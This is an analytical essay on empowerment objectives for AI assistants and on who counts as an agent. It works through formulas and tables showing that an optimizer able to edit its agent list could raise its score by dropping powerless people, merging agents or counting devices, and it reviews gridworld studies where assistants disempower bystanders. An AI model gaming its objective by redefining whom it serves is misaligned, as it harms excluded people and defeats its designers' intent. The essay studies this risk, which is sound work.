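# Empowerment objectives when the AI decides who counts as an agent

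## Empowerment as a goal, and the list of agents it needs

An empowerment objective is a goal that directs an AI system to increase what others are able to do. Suppose an assistant runs the doors, lifts and heating of an office building, and its score is the power of everyone in the building. To calculate that score, it needs a list of who counts as "everyone". The list presumably includes the people at their desks. It probably also includes the visitor in the lobby, and perhaps the cleaner, who comes at nine in the evening and is at home when the assistant calculates the score. The building also has a guide dog, a robot that vacuums the corridors, and a law firm that signs contracts and makes plans much as a person does. The phrase "the power of everyone" doesn't specify which of these count, and the assistant will act differently depending on which ones are on the list.

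If engineers write the list by hand, the assistant can raise its score only by changing what the people on the list are able to do. But an AI that works among people nobody registered in advance may have to recognise agents for itself. If it learns, chooses or can influence the rule that recognises them, it can also raise its score by changing the list, without helping anyone. This worry is so far theoretical. In the main experiments with empowering assistants, the designers fixed the beneficiary beforehand, so those experiments could not have shown an assistant redrawing its list. Indirect support comes from arithmetic about scores, known weaknesses of programs that detect agents, and evidence about learned objectives in general.

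### Power in bits

"Power" needs a number before anyone can maximise it, and the number that later work builds on comes from Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*. They wanted a single measure that would suit any organism, and noticed that sugar around a bacterium, rank for a chimpanzee and money for a person all bring more options and more influence over what happens next. To quantify this they turned to information theory, the mathematics of sending signals over unreliable lines. Treat an agent's action as the signal that goes in, and what comes later as the signal that comes out. The mutual information between the two is the number of bits that the outcome carries, on average, about the action:

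I(A; S) = Σ p(a) p(s | a) log₂ [ p(s | a) / p(s) ]

Here p(a) is the probability that the agent takes action a, p(s | a) is the probability that state s follows, and p(s) is the overall probability of s. Empowerment is the largest value this quantity can reach over all the probability distributions from which the agent might draw its actions:

E = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

Information theorists know this maximum as the capacity of the channel from A to S.

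Suppose a woman stands in a corridor with four doors, and each door reliably leads to a different room. If she picks each door a quarter of the time, you learn 2 bits from seeing which room she is in, because you can then identify which of four equally likely actions she took. If she picks the doors with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, you learn 1.75 bits, and if she always takes the first door, you learn nothing. Her empowerment is the maximum over all such probabilities, so it is 2 bits however she actually chooses. Blocking two of the doors would leave her two actions and 1 bit of empowerment. If all four doors were open but each led to a room picked at random, her empowerment would be zero, because the outcome would no longer depend on her choice.

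Even in this small case, someone has to define the actions and states before empowerment can be computed. If pushing at a blocked door counts as an action, and staying in the corridor counts as an outcome, there are three outcomes to tell apart, and empowerment becomes log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

Definitions of empowerment also differ in where the channel ends. Klyubin and colleagues end it at the agent's own sensor, a set number of steps after the actions, so control that the agent cannot perceive adds nothing. Most work on assistants ends it at the later state of the world. One reason, given by Jacob Cannell (2022) in the essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, is that an agent in front of a mirror scores very well on the sensor version because the mirror shows it so much of what it does.

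### Why give an AI this goal

Empowerment originally measured an agent's own power. It is appealing as a goal for an assistant because the assistant can help people without knowing what they want. The usual alternative is to infer a person's goal from their behaviour and help them achieve it, which can fail when the inference is wrong.

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) compared inferring a person's goal with maximising their empowerment in a gridworld, a small simulated floor of square cells. A simulated person stood in the middle with a heavy block on each side, and only the assistant could move the blocks. When the assistant considered two candidate goals and one was the true goal, the person reached it every time, in 2.57 steps on average. When neither was the true goal, the success rate fell to 55%. The assistant would sometimes park a block on top of the goal, and the person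 would wait beside it, which gave the assistant no further evidence about the goal. An assistant that maximised the person's empowerment avoided this failure and succeeded every time, though the person needed 4.8 steps. In a second test, 20 volunteers steered a simulated moon lander with the help of a copilot. They landed 33% of the time when the copilot's reward included a rough stand-in for empowerment, and 17% of the time when it didn't. When that term was weighted too heavily, however, the copilot hovered and never let them land.

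*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers et al., 2024) also offers a partial theoretical argument. It uses effective empowerment, which is the mutual information under the person's actual behaviour instead of the maximum over all possible behaviour, so the woman who always takes the first door has none. The paper proves that, at long enough horizons, effective empowerment gives a lower bound on the average reward a person can expect. The proof assumes that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states and that she can reach any of them. Real goals are spread much less evenly, and the paper gives the example of a couple whose choice of holidays narrows when they have a child. An assistant that maximised their empowerment could discourage them from having a child they want.

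Cannell makes a far larger claim, that a safe AI doesn't need a detailed model of human values because it "simply needs to empower us." His premise is instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that agents with very different final goals need much the same means: knowledge, wealth, health and influence. If that holds, a person's empowerment over a long enough horizon is a proxy for almost anything she might want. He adds that a selfish AI and an altruistic one would be nearly the same machine. Both would predict possible futures and estimate empowerment in them. The selfish AI would locate itself in those futures and use its own state in the estimate, while the altruistic one would use the states of others. He therefore expects research on one to carry over to the other, and alignment to be easier than many people think.

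One reader replied that such an AI would want you to accumulate resources and never spend them. Cannell accepted that a long horizon favours saving, and suggested using a shorter one or mixing in learned human values for the near term. That dispute is about whether empowerment is good to maximise for someone. Switching from self to others raises a separate difficulty, because "the states of others" can't be an input until something has identified the others in a predicted future.

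### The formula works on any channel

The formula can't determine which things are agents, because it takes a channel as given, and choosing the channel already means choosing the agent. Klyubin and colleagues start from an agent that already has a sensor and an actuator, and represent the rest of the system as one variable. In their survey *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) count it as a merit that the measure is universal, meaning that it applies to any system that can be described in probabilities. For finding agents, this is a drawback. The control unit of the lift in our building can send the cabin to any of four floors, so its empowerment is 2 bits, the same as for the woman in the corridor. A ventilation flap that draughts push into one of four positions, each of which warms a different room, also has an empowerment of 2 bits. The maximum is taken over hypothetical ways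 of choosing positions, so what actually moves the flap makes no difference.

Cannell himself says in the discussion under his essay that one can compute empowerment for an output channel that no agent controls, and that the result is the same as if an agent controlled it.

A high level of empowerment is a poor test of whether something is an agent. Cannell leans towards this test at the end of the essay, where he suggests that agents are systems that maintain a high channel capacity to future states of the world. Used as a simple cut-off, it would count the lift as an agent. Worse, it would exclude a woman stuck in a storeroom, who has almost no empowerment, just when she most needed help.

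In the section "Empower whom or what?", he asks whether an AI with this goal would serve all of humanity, or also aliens, animals, the earth as a whole, the dead and fictional characters. He answers that it might, depending on how widely it recognizes agency. He points out that people differ in the same way, since some extend their concern to plants and some act on behalf of the dead, and he expects wide recognition to hold up better over time. Earlier in the essay, he argues that an AI serving a narrow list of particular humans might try to end human reproduction, because raising children uses resources those humans could otherwise command. That conclusion no longer follows if the AI serves a broader group. Whether new children count as a loss or a gain therefore depends on the recognition model, which he calls "crucial" but does not specify.

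The question has two separate parts. The first, *membership*, is whether an entity such as the vacuuming robot is on the list at all. The second, *individuation*, is where one counted entity ends and the next begins. A couple who run the ground-floor café from one bank account might be one agent or two, and the law firm might be an agent in addition to its lawyers. The term *agent boundary* covers both parts. Cannell treats agency as fluid and hierarchical, so that the two halves of a brain are separate agents that normally act as one, and organisations are agents too. That may well be an accurate description, but it leaves the score with no definite number of agents to sum over.

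The AI must also identify agents over time. To compute a woman's empowerment ten years from now, it has to find her in its prediction of that year. Cannell finds this reassuring because it gives the AI a reason to make sure she still exists. But this is reassuring only if the AI recognizes her correctly, since an AI that mistook some altered successor for her would credit her with the successor's power.

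Another remark in the same discussion comes close to the problem of the changed list. A commenter imagines a man who learns that someone else is helpless and finds the thought unpleasant. He can relieve that feeling by helping, by no longer thinking about the person, or by excluding them from the circle of agents he cares about. The commenter saw no way to ensure that he would reliably help. This analogy from human psychology is not evidence about machines, but the problem has the same structure.

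### Who has filled in the list so far

Published systems have avoided the question of who counts as an agent because their designers specify whom to help. In the gridworld of Du and colleagues, the assistant receives the person's position as input and never has to tell the person from the blocks. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, designate one agent as the "leader" and train a second to maximise the number of states the leader can reach. They still had to separate the leader from the helper, because the state of their world includes both agents and a naive measure would have rewarded the helper for variety in its own movements. They did this by conditioning the measure on the helper's actions. Myers and colleagues, who tested their method in a cooking game, do raise the question of whom to empower.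 They assume a single human and observe that this amounts to empowering every agent other than the assistant, which is true as long as the human is the only other agent. More recently, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to language models that help programmers. Their assistant learns to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where a real decision begins. In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred it to the baseline. The assistant helps whoever is typing, so it doesn't have to work out who the agent is.

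Naming the beneficiary keeps the assistant from seeking a better one, but it does nothing for people left off the list. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a bystander to such gridworlds, who pursues their own goals and does not figure in the assistant's objective. They compared the bystander's empowerment under the trained assistant with that under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. Depending on the conditions, the bystander was worse off with the trained assistant in 27% to 96% of the generated worlds. How often this happened depended heavily on what the assistant was maximising, even when the layout of the world was the same. The assistant does not have to be hostile to disempower others. For example, an office scheduling assistant could keep reserving scarce meeting rooms for one manager without accounting for everyone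 else's lost flexibility. The experiments used simulated people and a fixed list, so they measure the effect of being left off that list.

### More than one on the list

The obvious remedy is to add the bystander to the list. The objective then needs an *aggregation rule*, a formula that turns the empowerment of all counted entities into one score. If one person has 2 bits of empowerment and another has 1, the sum is 3, the mean is 1.5 and the minimum is 1. An assistant that maximises the minimum will attend to the second person and largely ignore the first. Heitzig and Potham (2026) work out such a rule for many people in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, but they take the set of humans as given.

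If nobody supplies the set of agents, the AI needs an *agent detector*, a rule or trained model that decides which entities count as agents in the objective. The building's register of staff badges could serve as a crude detector, but it would miss the visitor and still count an employee who left last year and kept the badge. A *fixed detector* keeps the same rule or parameters while the AI acts. A *learned detector* gets its parameters from data, and it is also fixed if its makers freeze it after training instead of letting it keep updating.

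A detector relies on the AI's *world model*, its internal model of what exists, what can happen and how actions change the world. Salge and colleagues point out that even an agent that computes its own empowerment gets only an approximation, because a poor model skews the value. An assistant that estimates someone else's empowerment is in no better position. The world model has an *ontology*, the set of things and properties it uses to describe the world. If the building's ontology consists of rooms, bodies and badges, the law firm does not appear in it. If it consists of air temperatures and readings from motion sensors, the lawyers do not appear in it either, and a detector that looks for people has nothing to work on until somebody specifies which patterns of readings count as a person.

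The score can go up for two reasons. The assistant may repair the lift, so that people on the upper floors can get about again, or the detector may begin to count the vacuuming robot as an agent. In the second case, the total may rise even though nobody can do anything they couldn't before. The *membership effect* is the part of a change in score that comes from a change in the list of agents, not from a change in anyone's power.

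## What an optimizer gains by changing who counts

The aggregation rule determines how much changing the list of people can change the score, and whether a longer or shorter list raises it. The most carefully argued rule for aggregating power across many people comes from Heitzig and Potham's *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), and they derived it again from explicit axioms in 2026. They wanted an AI that spreads power widely and protects people who have little of it, and their rule achieves this when the list is fixed. If the AI could edit the list, the same rule would reward it most for removing the people with the least power.

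### From one goal to a score for everyone

The calculation starts with one person and one goal. A goal is a set of states of the world that she might want to bring about, such as all those in which she is on the roof terrace. Her *goal-attainment capability*, C, is 1 if the world is already in such a state. Otherwise it is the capability she can expect to have one step later, multiplied by a discount factor γ a little below 1:

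C(s) = γ · E[ C(s′) ]

If everything ends before she gets there, C is 0. So C is the probability that she reaches the goal, discounted for delay. If the lift takes two steps to reach the terrace and gets there 90% of the time, and γ is 0.95, her capability is 0.95² × 0.9, or about 0.81. The expectation relies on a model of how people act when they have a given goal, including their mistakes. The AI doesn't try to guess which goal she has.

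*Individual power*, I, combines her capabilities over all the goals she might have:

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham favour 2. A person who can reach any of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits, so the woman in the corridor with four doors still has 2. The measure differs from channel capacity when outcomes are unreliable. Suppose she can choose between two coin tosses, each with its own pair of possible outcomes. Her choice determines which pair the outcome will come from, so the channel capacity is 1 bit. But she can bring about each of the four outcomes with a probability of at most one half, so with ζ = 2 and no discounting her power is log₂(4 × ¼) = 0. The measure also accounts for human error, so an assistant that maximised it would stop adding options once a longer menu caused too many mistakes, whereas one that maximised channel capacity would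 offer her as many options as possible.

*Present aggregate power*, P, turns everyone's individual power into one number:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The sum runs over people, and ξ sets how strongly the rule favours those with little power. With ξ = 1, a person with 0 bits adds 1 to the sum, a person with 1 bit adds ½, and a person with 2 bits adds ¼. Because of the minus sign, P rises as the sum falls. P can be negative, and is −1 for two people with no power.

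The AI then combines P over future moments and uncertain outcomes into a long-term score. It selects actions by "soft" maximisation, which makes higher-scoring actions more likely but not guaranteed. Heitzig and Potham use this method because they expect their measure to miss some aspects of power, and full maximisation might ruin whatever it misses.

### The axioms behind P

Heitzig and Potham list conditions that an aggregate of power should meet and prove that only this formula meets them, apart from the choice of ξ and of the unit.

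Several of the conditions are standard in welfare economics. P should depend only on individuals' power, not on who they are, and should rise whenever anyone's power rises. When the AI compares two states, people who have the same power in both shouldn't affect the ranking. A classical theorem by the economist Gérard Debreu shows that a rule of this kind must apply some increasing function f to each person's power, add up the results and transform the total.

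Axiom P4, "Disempowerment Focus", is less usual. It requires that adding an all-powerful person, one whose I tends to infinity, leaves P unchanged, which forces f towards zero as power grows. Axiom P5 requires the ranking of states to stay the same if every capability shrinks by a common factor, which leaves only a few possible shapes for f. To choose among these, Heitzig and Potham offer two alternative axioms. P6, aversion to inequality, requires that shifting power from a stronger person to a weaker one, without reversing their order, raises P. Under P7, some losses to one person can't be offset by any gain to another, equally powerful person. Either axiom leaves f(I) = −α · 2^(−ξI), where α is a positive constant. The last condition, P8, requires a person's power over two unrelated situations together to be the sum of her power over each, which yields the logarithm.

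The result strongly protects people with little power. With ξ = 1, if two people have 1 bit each and one drops to 0, no increase in the other's power can make up for the loss. With ξ = 2, even unlimited gains to three others wouldn't make up for it. The 2025 paper sets ξ = 1 to protect a person's last choice between two options. Smaller losses are easier to offset. If someone with a great many options loses one, the AI can compensate by giving two more to a person with equally many, or five more to a person with twice as many.

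P4 is the only one of these axioms that compares populations of different sizes, and it covers only the addition of someone all-powerful. Both papers take the set of humans as an input, and neither describes an AI that can change it. Both list "who counts as human" as an open issue, which "might arise" in very large contexts according to the 2025 paper and is "likely to arise" according to the 2026 paper. They warn separately about "convenient" but inaccurate world models.

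### Three people, four rules

Suppose A, B and C have 3, 2 and 0 bits of power, and C is the woman stuck in the storeroom. The table gives the score under four rules, with ξ = 1 for P. It also shows what happens to each score if the AI drops C from the list, unlocks the storeroom and so gives C 2 bits, or counts the lift, which has 2 bits, as a fourth agent. None of the papers works through this example. The figures are calculated from the formulas alone and don't show how a trained system would behave.

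| Rule | A, B and C | C dropped | C raised to 2 bits | Lift added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 5 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Mean | 1.67 | 2.5 | 2.33 | 1.75 |
| Minimum | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| P | −0.46 | 1.42 | 0.68 | −0.70 |

If the AI maximizes the agents' mean empowerment, it scores higher by removing C from the list of agents than by freeing her. If it maximizes the minimum, both raise the score equally, so an AI that found the list easier to change than the lock would have a reason to leave her locked in. If it maximizes the sum, removing C gains nothing, but the score rises as much when the detector counts the lift as an agent as when C gets out.

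Under P, dropping C raises the score about 1.6 times as much as freeing her, because of P4. The sum inside the logarithm starts at ⅛ + ¼ + 1 = 1.375, and C's term is the 1. Giving her power shrinks that term to ¼ at 2 bits and about a thousandth at 10 bits, and it approaches zero as her power grows without limit. Dropping her removes the term at once, leaving 0.375. Dropping C therefore scores the same as making her infinitely powerful, and higher than any help an AI could actually give her.

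Removing a stronger person would raise the score less, by 0.29 for B and 0.14 for A, compared with 1.87 for C. Inequality aversion makes C the most rewarding person to help, but also the most rewarding to remove. The protection of her last bit fails in the same way. Two people with 1 bit each give P = 0. If one of them loses her bit, P can't rise above 0 while she is on the list, whatever the other gains. Taking her off the list brings P to 1 without any change in the other's power.

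Each rule treats an absent person as if she had a certain amount of power. That amount is 0 bits under the sum, the average of everyone else's power under the mean, the lowest power among everyone else under the minimum, and infinite under P. The optimizer scores higher by helping someone than by dropping her only if the help lifts her above that level.

A different formula could move the level but not remove it. If a rule adds up a contribution from each person, and each contribution rises with her power, the contribution can be zero at one level of power at most. Only at that level does her presence make no difference to the total. For example, if the rule subtracted 1 bit for each person, dropping C would raise the score from 2 to 3, and so would adding the lift. Population ethics, the study of how to compare populations of different sizes, has the same difficulty with welfare in place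 of power, and Heitzig and Potham expect its problems to carry over.

### The best list when membership is free

If the AI could put anything on the list or take it off, the four rules would lead to very different lists.

| Rule | Changes to the list that raise the score | Best list |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Adding anything with positive power | Everything with positive power |
| Mean | Adding anything above the average, dropping anything below it | Only the most powerful entity |
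| Minimum | Dropping whoever has least | Only the most powerful entity |
| P | Dropping anyone | Nobody |

If several entities tie for most powerful, the mean and the minimum are the same whether the list contains any or all of them. Under the sum, the best list includes the ventilation flap as well as the lawyers.

In the 2025 version, an empty list gives the AI the highest possible reward. P itself is infinite for an empty list, since the tally is 0 and −log₂ 0 is infinite, so a program computing it might report an error. But the AI's reward at each moment is −(Σ X^(−ξ))^η, where X is 2^I and η is a constant above 1. This is negative for any list with people on it and 0 for an empty one. If the list had to include at least one name, the best list would be A alone, with a score of 3, as it is under the mean and the minimum.

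Soft maximisation weakens the incentive only somewhat. In their experiment, Heitzig and Potham set η to 1.1 and β, which controls how strongly the AI prefers better actions, to 5. If an AI with these settings could only drop C or raise her to 2 bits, and nothing followed, it would drop her about 17 times as often as it helped her.

That experiment could not have revealed the problem, because it had only one simulated human. The human was shut behind a locked door in a small gridworld, and in all five training runs the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. With one person on the list and ξ = 1, the sum, mean, minimum and P all equal that person's power, so the choice among them makes no difference.

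The formulas also give the same result whatever the reason someone is removed from the list. If C died and the list dropped the dead, P would rise by 1.87, just as it would if a detector stopped recognising her. The fixed set in the two papers prevents this because she would still be counted, with no power.

A completely free list is an extreme case. Most detectors will recognise an adult who is talking to them, and an AI may be able to change only borderline verdicts. Even so, the table shows that an AI that maximises a sum gains from false positives (entities the detector counts by mistake), while one that maximises P gains from false negatives (people the detector misses).

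### Merging and splitting

The score can also change while everyone stays on the list, if the AI changes how it groups people into agents. Suppose the couple who run the café have 1 bit each. As two agents, they give P = −log₂(½ + ½) = 0. If their choices are independent, they have four joint options, so as one agent they have 2 bits and P = 2, even though neither of them can do anything new.

The effect depends on how the two people's powers combine. In the next table, they each control their own lamp, share a switch that either can set, or share a safe that opens only if both turn their keys. The figures for two separate agents measure each person's power while the other does nothing. Once the two are merged, the list has only one entry, so all four rules give the same score. This arithmetic doesn't come from any of the papers either.

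| What the two control | Sum, as two agents | Mean or minimum, as two agents | P, as two agents | Any rule, as one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lamp each | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| One shared switch | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A safe with two keys | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

With the shared switch, an optimizer can raise the sum by counting the two people as separate agents. The switch has two positions, so it gives only 1 bit of control, but the sum includes that bit once for each agent. If ten people could each set the switch, the sum could include it ten times. With the safe, the optimizer can raise the sum by counting the two people as one agent, because neither key works alone. With a lamp each, the sum is the same whether they count as one agent or two.

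Merging raises P in all three cases and in general. A merged agent has at least as much power as either of its parts, since one part can always do nothing, so its single term in the tally is smaller than the two terms it replaces combined. The gain is greatest for large groups. If the law firm has twenty lawyers with 1 bit each and their choices are independent, P is −3.3 when they are listed as individuals and 20 when they are listed as a firm. Listing the firm in addition to its lawyers lowers P, and it raises the sum because the same control counts twice.

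Merging also hides what happens inside the merged agent. Suppose one of the café owners takes over all the decisions, so that he has 2 bits and she has 0. Their P drops from 0 to −0.32 if the AI counts them as two agents, but stays at 2 if it counts them as one. The aversion to inequality applies only between entries on the list, so an AI that treated couples, firms or countries as single agents would have no reason to prevent domination within them.

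*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* uses a single human to represent every agent other than the assistant. If two people shared the kitchen, they would be merged into one agent. The empowerment score would then measure their joint influence, which could be high even if one of them had none.

As an alternative, Heitzig and Potham briefly mention defining collective power for every possible group of humans, based on the goals each group can attain together, and calculating P from all of them. The AI would then have no grouping to choose. However, the number of groups grows quickly, from 7 for three people to more than a million for twenty, and the calculation would still require knowing who the humans are.

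### What omission costs the person left out

Removing C from the formula harms her only afterwards, because the AI's score no longer falls when it makes her worse off. The evidence on this harm concerns a person who was never on the list.

The first version of *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), a gridworld study with a bystander, concluded that AI objectives that look aligned when one person is present can become misaligned when there are several. The current version describes the test suite, Disempower-Grid, in detail. Each world is a five-by-five grid with walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The two simulated people walk towards their own goals, and whenever one of them arrives, a new goal appears elsewhere. The assistant learns by trial and error, and its reward is the user's effective empowerment over the next three steps. The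 researchers compare it with an assistant that acts at random.

They generated 100 layouts for each of four sets of abilities. For comparison, they also trained assistants that inferred the user's goal and helped with it. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander was disempowered.

| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
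| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The standard errors are between 2 and 5 percentage points, and the two objectives differ significantly only in the last two rows. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant with a particular goal treats the bystander's movements as noise and freezes the bystander to remove that noise. An assistant that maximises empowerment already assumes a randomly moving bystander when it estimates the user's future, so it has less reason to do this. More capable assistants didn't always do more harm. Among the assistants that maximised empowerment, those that could move any box disempowered the bystander less often than those that had to stand next to one, perhaps because they had more ways to help the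 user.

In some layouts, the assistant harmed the bystander through active obstruction. An assistant that could only push boxes moved them towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on that goal for the rest of the episode. In another layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box. The assistant could have moved the box but learned to leave it, because the user's goals never appeared in that corner and freeing the bystander never helped the user.

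The trapped bystander is the closest parallel to C, but leaving the box alone counts as disempowerment only because the assistant is compared with one that moves boxes at random and sometimes frees the bystander by luck. If the comparison were with an assistant that did nothing, the bystander would have lost nothing. The percentages therefore mix cases in which the assistant took power away with cases in which it failed to give any. They also come from small artificial worlds in which the people never change their behaviour in response to the assistant.

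Yang and colleagues also tested an assistant that counted the bystander, maximising the sum of both people's empowerment with equal weights. They used 110 layouts of a task in which each person had to pick up a key before entering the goal. In 106 of these layouts, the assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander. With the joint objective, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of the 106 and showed no significant change in the rest. The bystander also reached more goals, but the user reached fewer. The researchers see no obvious way to choose the weights, and they doubt that the method would scale to many bystanders, because the assistant would have to know what actions each of them can take. In the gridworld, the designers supply that knowledge and specify that the bystander is an agent and the boxes are not.

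## How a machine can detect agents

Without such a specification, an assistant would have to tell the bystander from the boxes by itself. It could change how the world works and see which objects adapt. It could check whether a goal explains an object's movements better than a simple rule does, or search its data for groups of variables that are nearly independent of everything else. Or it could learn from examples that people have labelled. These methods make different mistakes, and some classify the same object in opposite ways.

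### Changing what an action leads to

A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly will stop the water as well as a plumber could. If the pipe were wider, the plumber would bring a bigger plug, but the rock would stay the same size. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this difference to define an agent as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions had different consequences.

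Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse can head left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability p = 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. There is cheese in the right-hand square with probability q = 0.9, and in the left-hand square otherwise. If the mouse heads right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

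and if it heads left, with probability 0.30. A mouse that wants cheese will therefore head right. Now an experimenter changes q to 0.1 and lets the mouse run enough trials to find out. Heading right now succeeds 30% of the time and heading left 70%, so the mouse should switch to the left. It should also switch if the cheese stays mostly on the right but p falls to 0.25, because it then usually slips to the side it was avoiding. A clockwork mouse that always rolls right would keep doing so in every case.

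To turn this into an algorithm, Kenton and colleagues use two sorts of variable. *Object-level variables* describe what happens in a single trial: which way the mouse heads, where it ends up and whether it gets the cheese. *Mechanism variables* describe the rules that produce those events: the mouse's policy, the slipperiness of the ice and the probable location of the cheese. Picking the mouse up and putting it on the left changes an object-level variable and reveals nothing about agency. To test for agency, they change one mechanism variable, such as q, and check whether another, the policy, changes in response.

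The algorithm takes the results of many such experiments as input. In each, the experimenter changes one variable and observes whether a second responds, while holding the rest fixed. But many things that aren't agents also respond to their surroundings, such as a wooden door that sticks in damp weather, so the algorithm also checks whether the response depends on its consequences. If the mouse's choice no longer affected where it ended up, the mouse would have no reason to adapt to the location of the cheese, whereas the door would stick even if nobody ever used it. A similar check separates goals from means. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adapting to the ice, which shows that it valued the position only as a way to get the cheese. The algorithm outputs a diagram showing which variables are decisions, which are goals, and which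 of these belong to the same agent.

Whether a thermostat counts as an agent depends on whether the test includes the process that created it. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in the cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as one. Kenton and colleagues treat a policy trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error, in the same way. Once engineers freeze the policy, it generally can't adapt to a change in what its actions do, so it isn't an agent, but the training process is. By this reasoning, a spinal reflex owes its apparent purpose to evolution. People pass the test on their own because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again.

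Even people pass only if they learn about the change. Kenton and colleagues say their method reliably recognises humans because one can tell them what is different, but a visitor who is asleep or doesn't understand the announcement would behave like a device during the test. The woman in the storeroom is a more encouraging case. She has almost no empowerment, but she would behave differently if the door were open, and this can count as evidence that she is an agent if the experiments include opening the door. If she stays locked in throughout, none of her choices makes a difference, and she has nothing to adapt to.

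*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts this causal definition under the name "functional agency", to distinguish it from agency that involves experience. A system can have functional agency without having any interests, so passing the test doesn't show that more power would be good for it.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their algorithm gives the right diagram under five assumptions, and show what goes wrong when one of them fails. In one example, a robot assists a human and both have the same goal, but only the human observes what that goal is. The algorithm assigns all their decisions to a single agent. This is a problem for an empowerment objective, because it would merge a perfectly helpful assistant with its user. It could also merge the couple who run the café, if they wanted all the same things. In another example, the algorithm misses an agent whose choices affect its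 own goal only through someone else's response to its policy. A landlord might gain nothing from any particular eviction, but have tenants who pay on time because they know he evicts. The algorithm would classify his decision as a chance event.

### Who chooses the variables

Someone must choose the variables before the causal test can start. If the chosen set leaves out a goal but includes its immediate causes, the algorithm labels those causes as goals. If it leaves out a decision, the algorithm labels that decision's immediate effects as decisions. Someone must also say which variables are mechanisms, and *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) objects that the definition doesn't determine this. It points out that a diagram of the same mouse and cheese can be drawn with or without mechanism variables. The algorithm finds an agent only in the diagram that includes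 them.

One reply is that repetition separates mechanisms from object-level variables. If the mouse plays the same game many times and can learn only between rounds, then whatever stays the same across rounds is a mechanism, and whatever happens within a single round is object-level. This answers the objection about mechanisms fairly well for something repeated, such as people using a lift every day, but less well for an event that happens once, such as a fire. Repetition also doesn't determine which quantities to measure. Kenton and colleagues accept this, and call a choice of variables a "frame" for modelling the system. They suggest, for example, that it should be clear how to measure each variable and how to intervene on it, but they don't claim that only one choice is right.

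The frame can change the number of agents. Many reinforcement-learning systems have an actor that selects actions and a critic that estimates how much reward each action will bring. In a detailed model, the algorithm finds two agents, because the actor's goal is to choose actions the critic rates highly and the critic's goal is to estimate reward accurately. In a coarser model that omits the exchange between them, it finds only one. Kenton and colleagues consider both models accurate. The choice between them matters for an empowerment objective, because merging two agents into one always raises the aggregate P.

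An assistant also can't rearrange people's lives to see how they adapt, and MacDermott and colleagues describe the algorithm as theoretical. The assistant might run the experiments in its world model instead, where they are easier to run. But it would then be testing its own model of the woman in the storeroom, and errors in that model could lead it to the wrong conclusion about her.

### Explaining behaviour with goals

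A machine can look for agents by observation alone, without running experiments. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that people predict some things by their mechanism and others by their goals. Someone could say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but would then have to explain why it takes a parabolic path, which Newton's laws predict directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it's cold, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the room near the set temperature". At the other extreme, a mechanical description of the neural network that selects moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, would be an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short.

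Orseau and colleagues therefore count AlphaGo's network as an agent, even though it only reacts to the board. Kenton and colleagues generally do not count a frozen network like this. If the robot that vacuums our building's corridors ran on a frozen policy, two reasonable detectors could give different answers about whether it belonged on the list of agents.

Orseau and colleagues turn the comparison into a probability. The input is a record of what a system observed and did. They calculate how probable that behaviour would be for a *device*, which responds to its inputs by fixed rules, and for an *agent*, which selects actions that serve a goal. If both explanations are equally likely at the outset, Bayes' rule gives

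P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [ P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device) ]

They tested this on a triangle that moves around a small maze containing four coloured balloons. If the triangle is a device, its next move depends only on its last move and what is directly in front of it. If it is an agent, it heads for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. In the table, surprise is the negative natural logarithm of the probability each explanation assigns to the behaviour, so a lower figure means a better explanation.

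| What the triangle did | Surprise if a device | Surprise if an agent | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Almost 0 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 0.999 |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Almost 1 |
| Headed for one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Almost 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | 0.08 |

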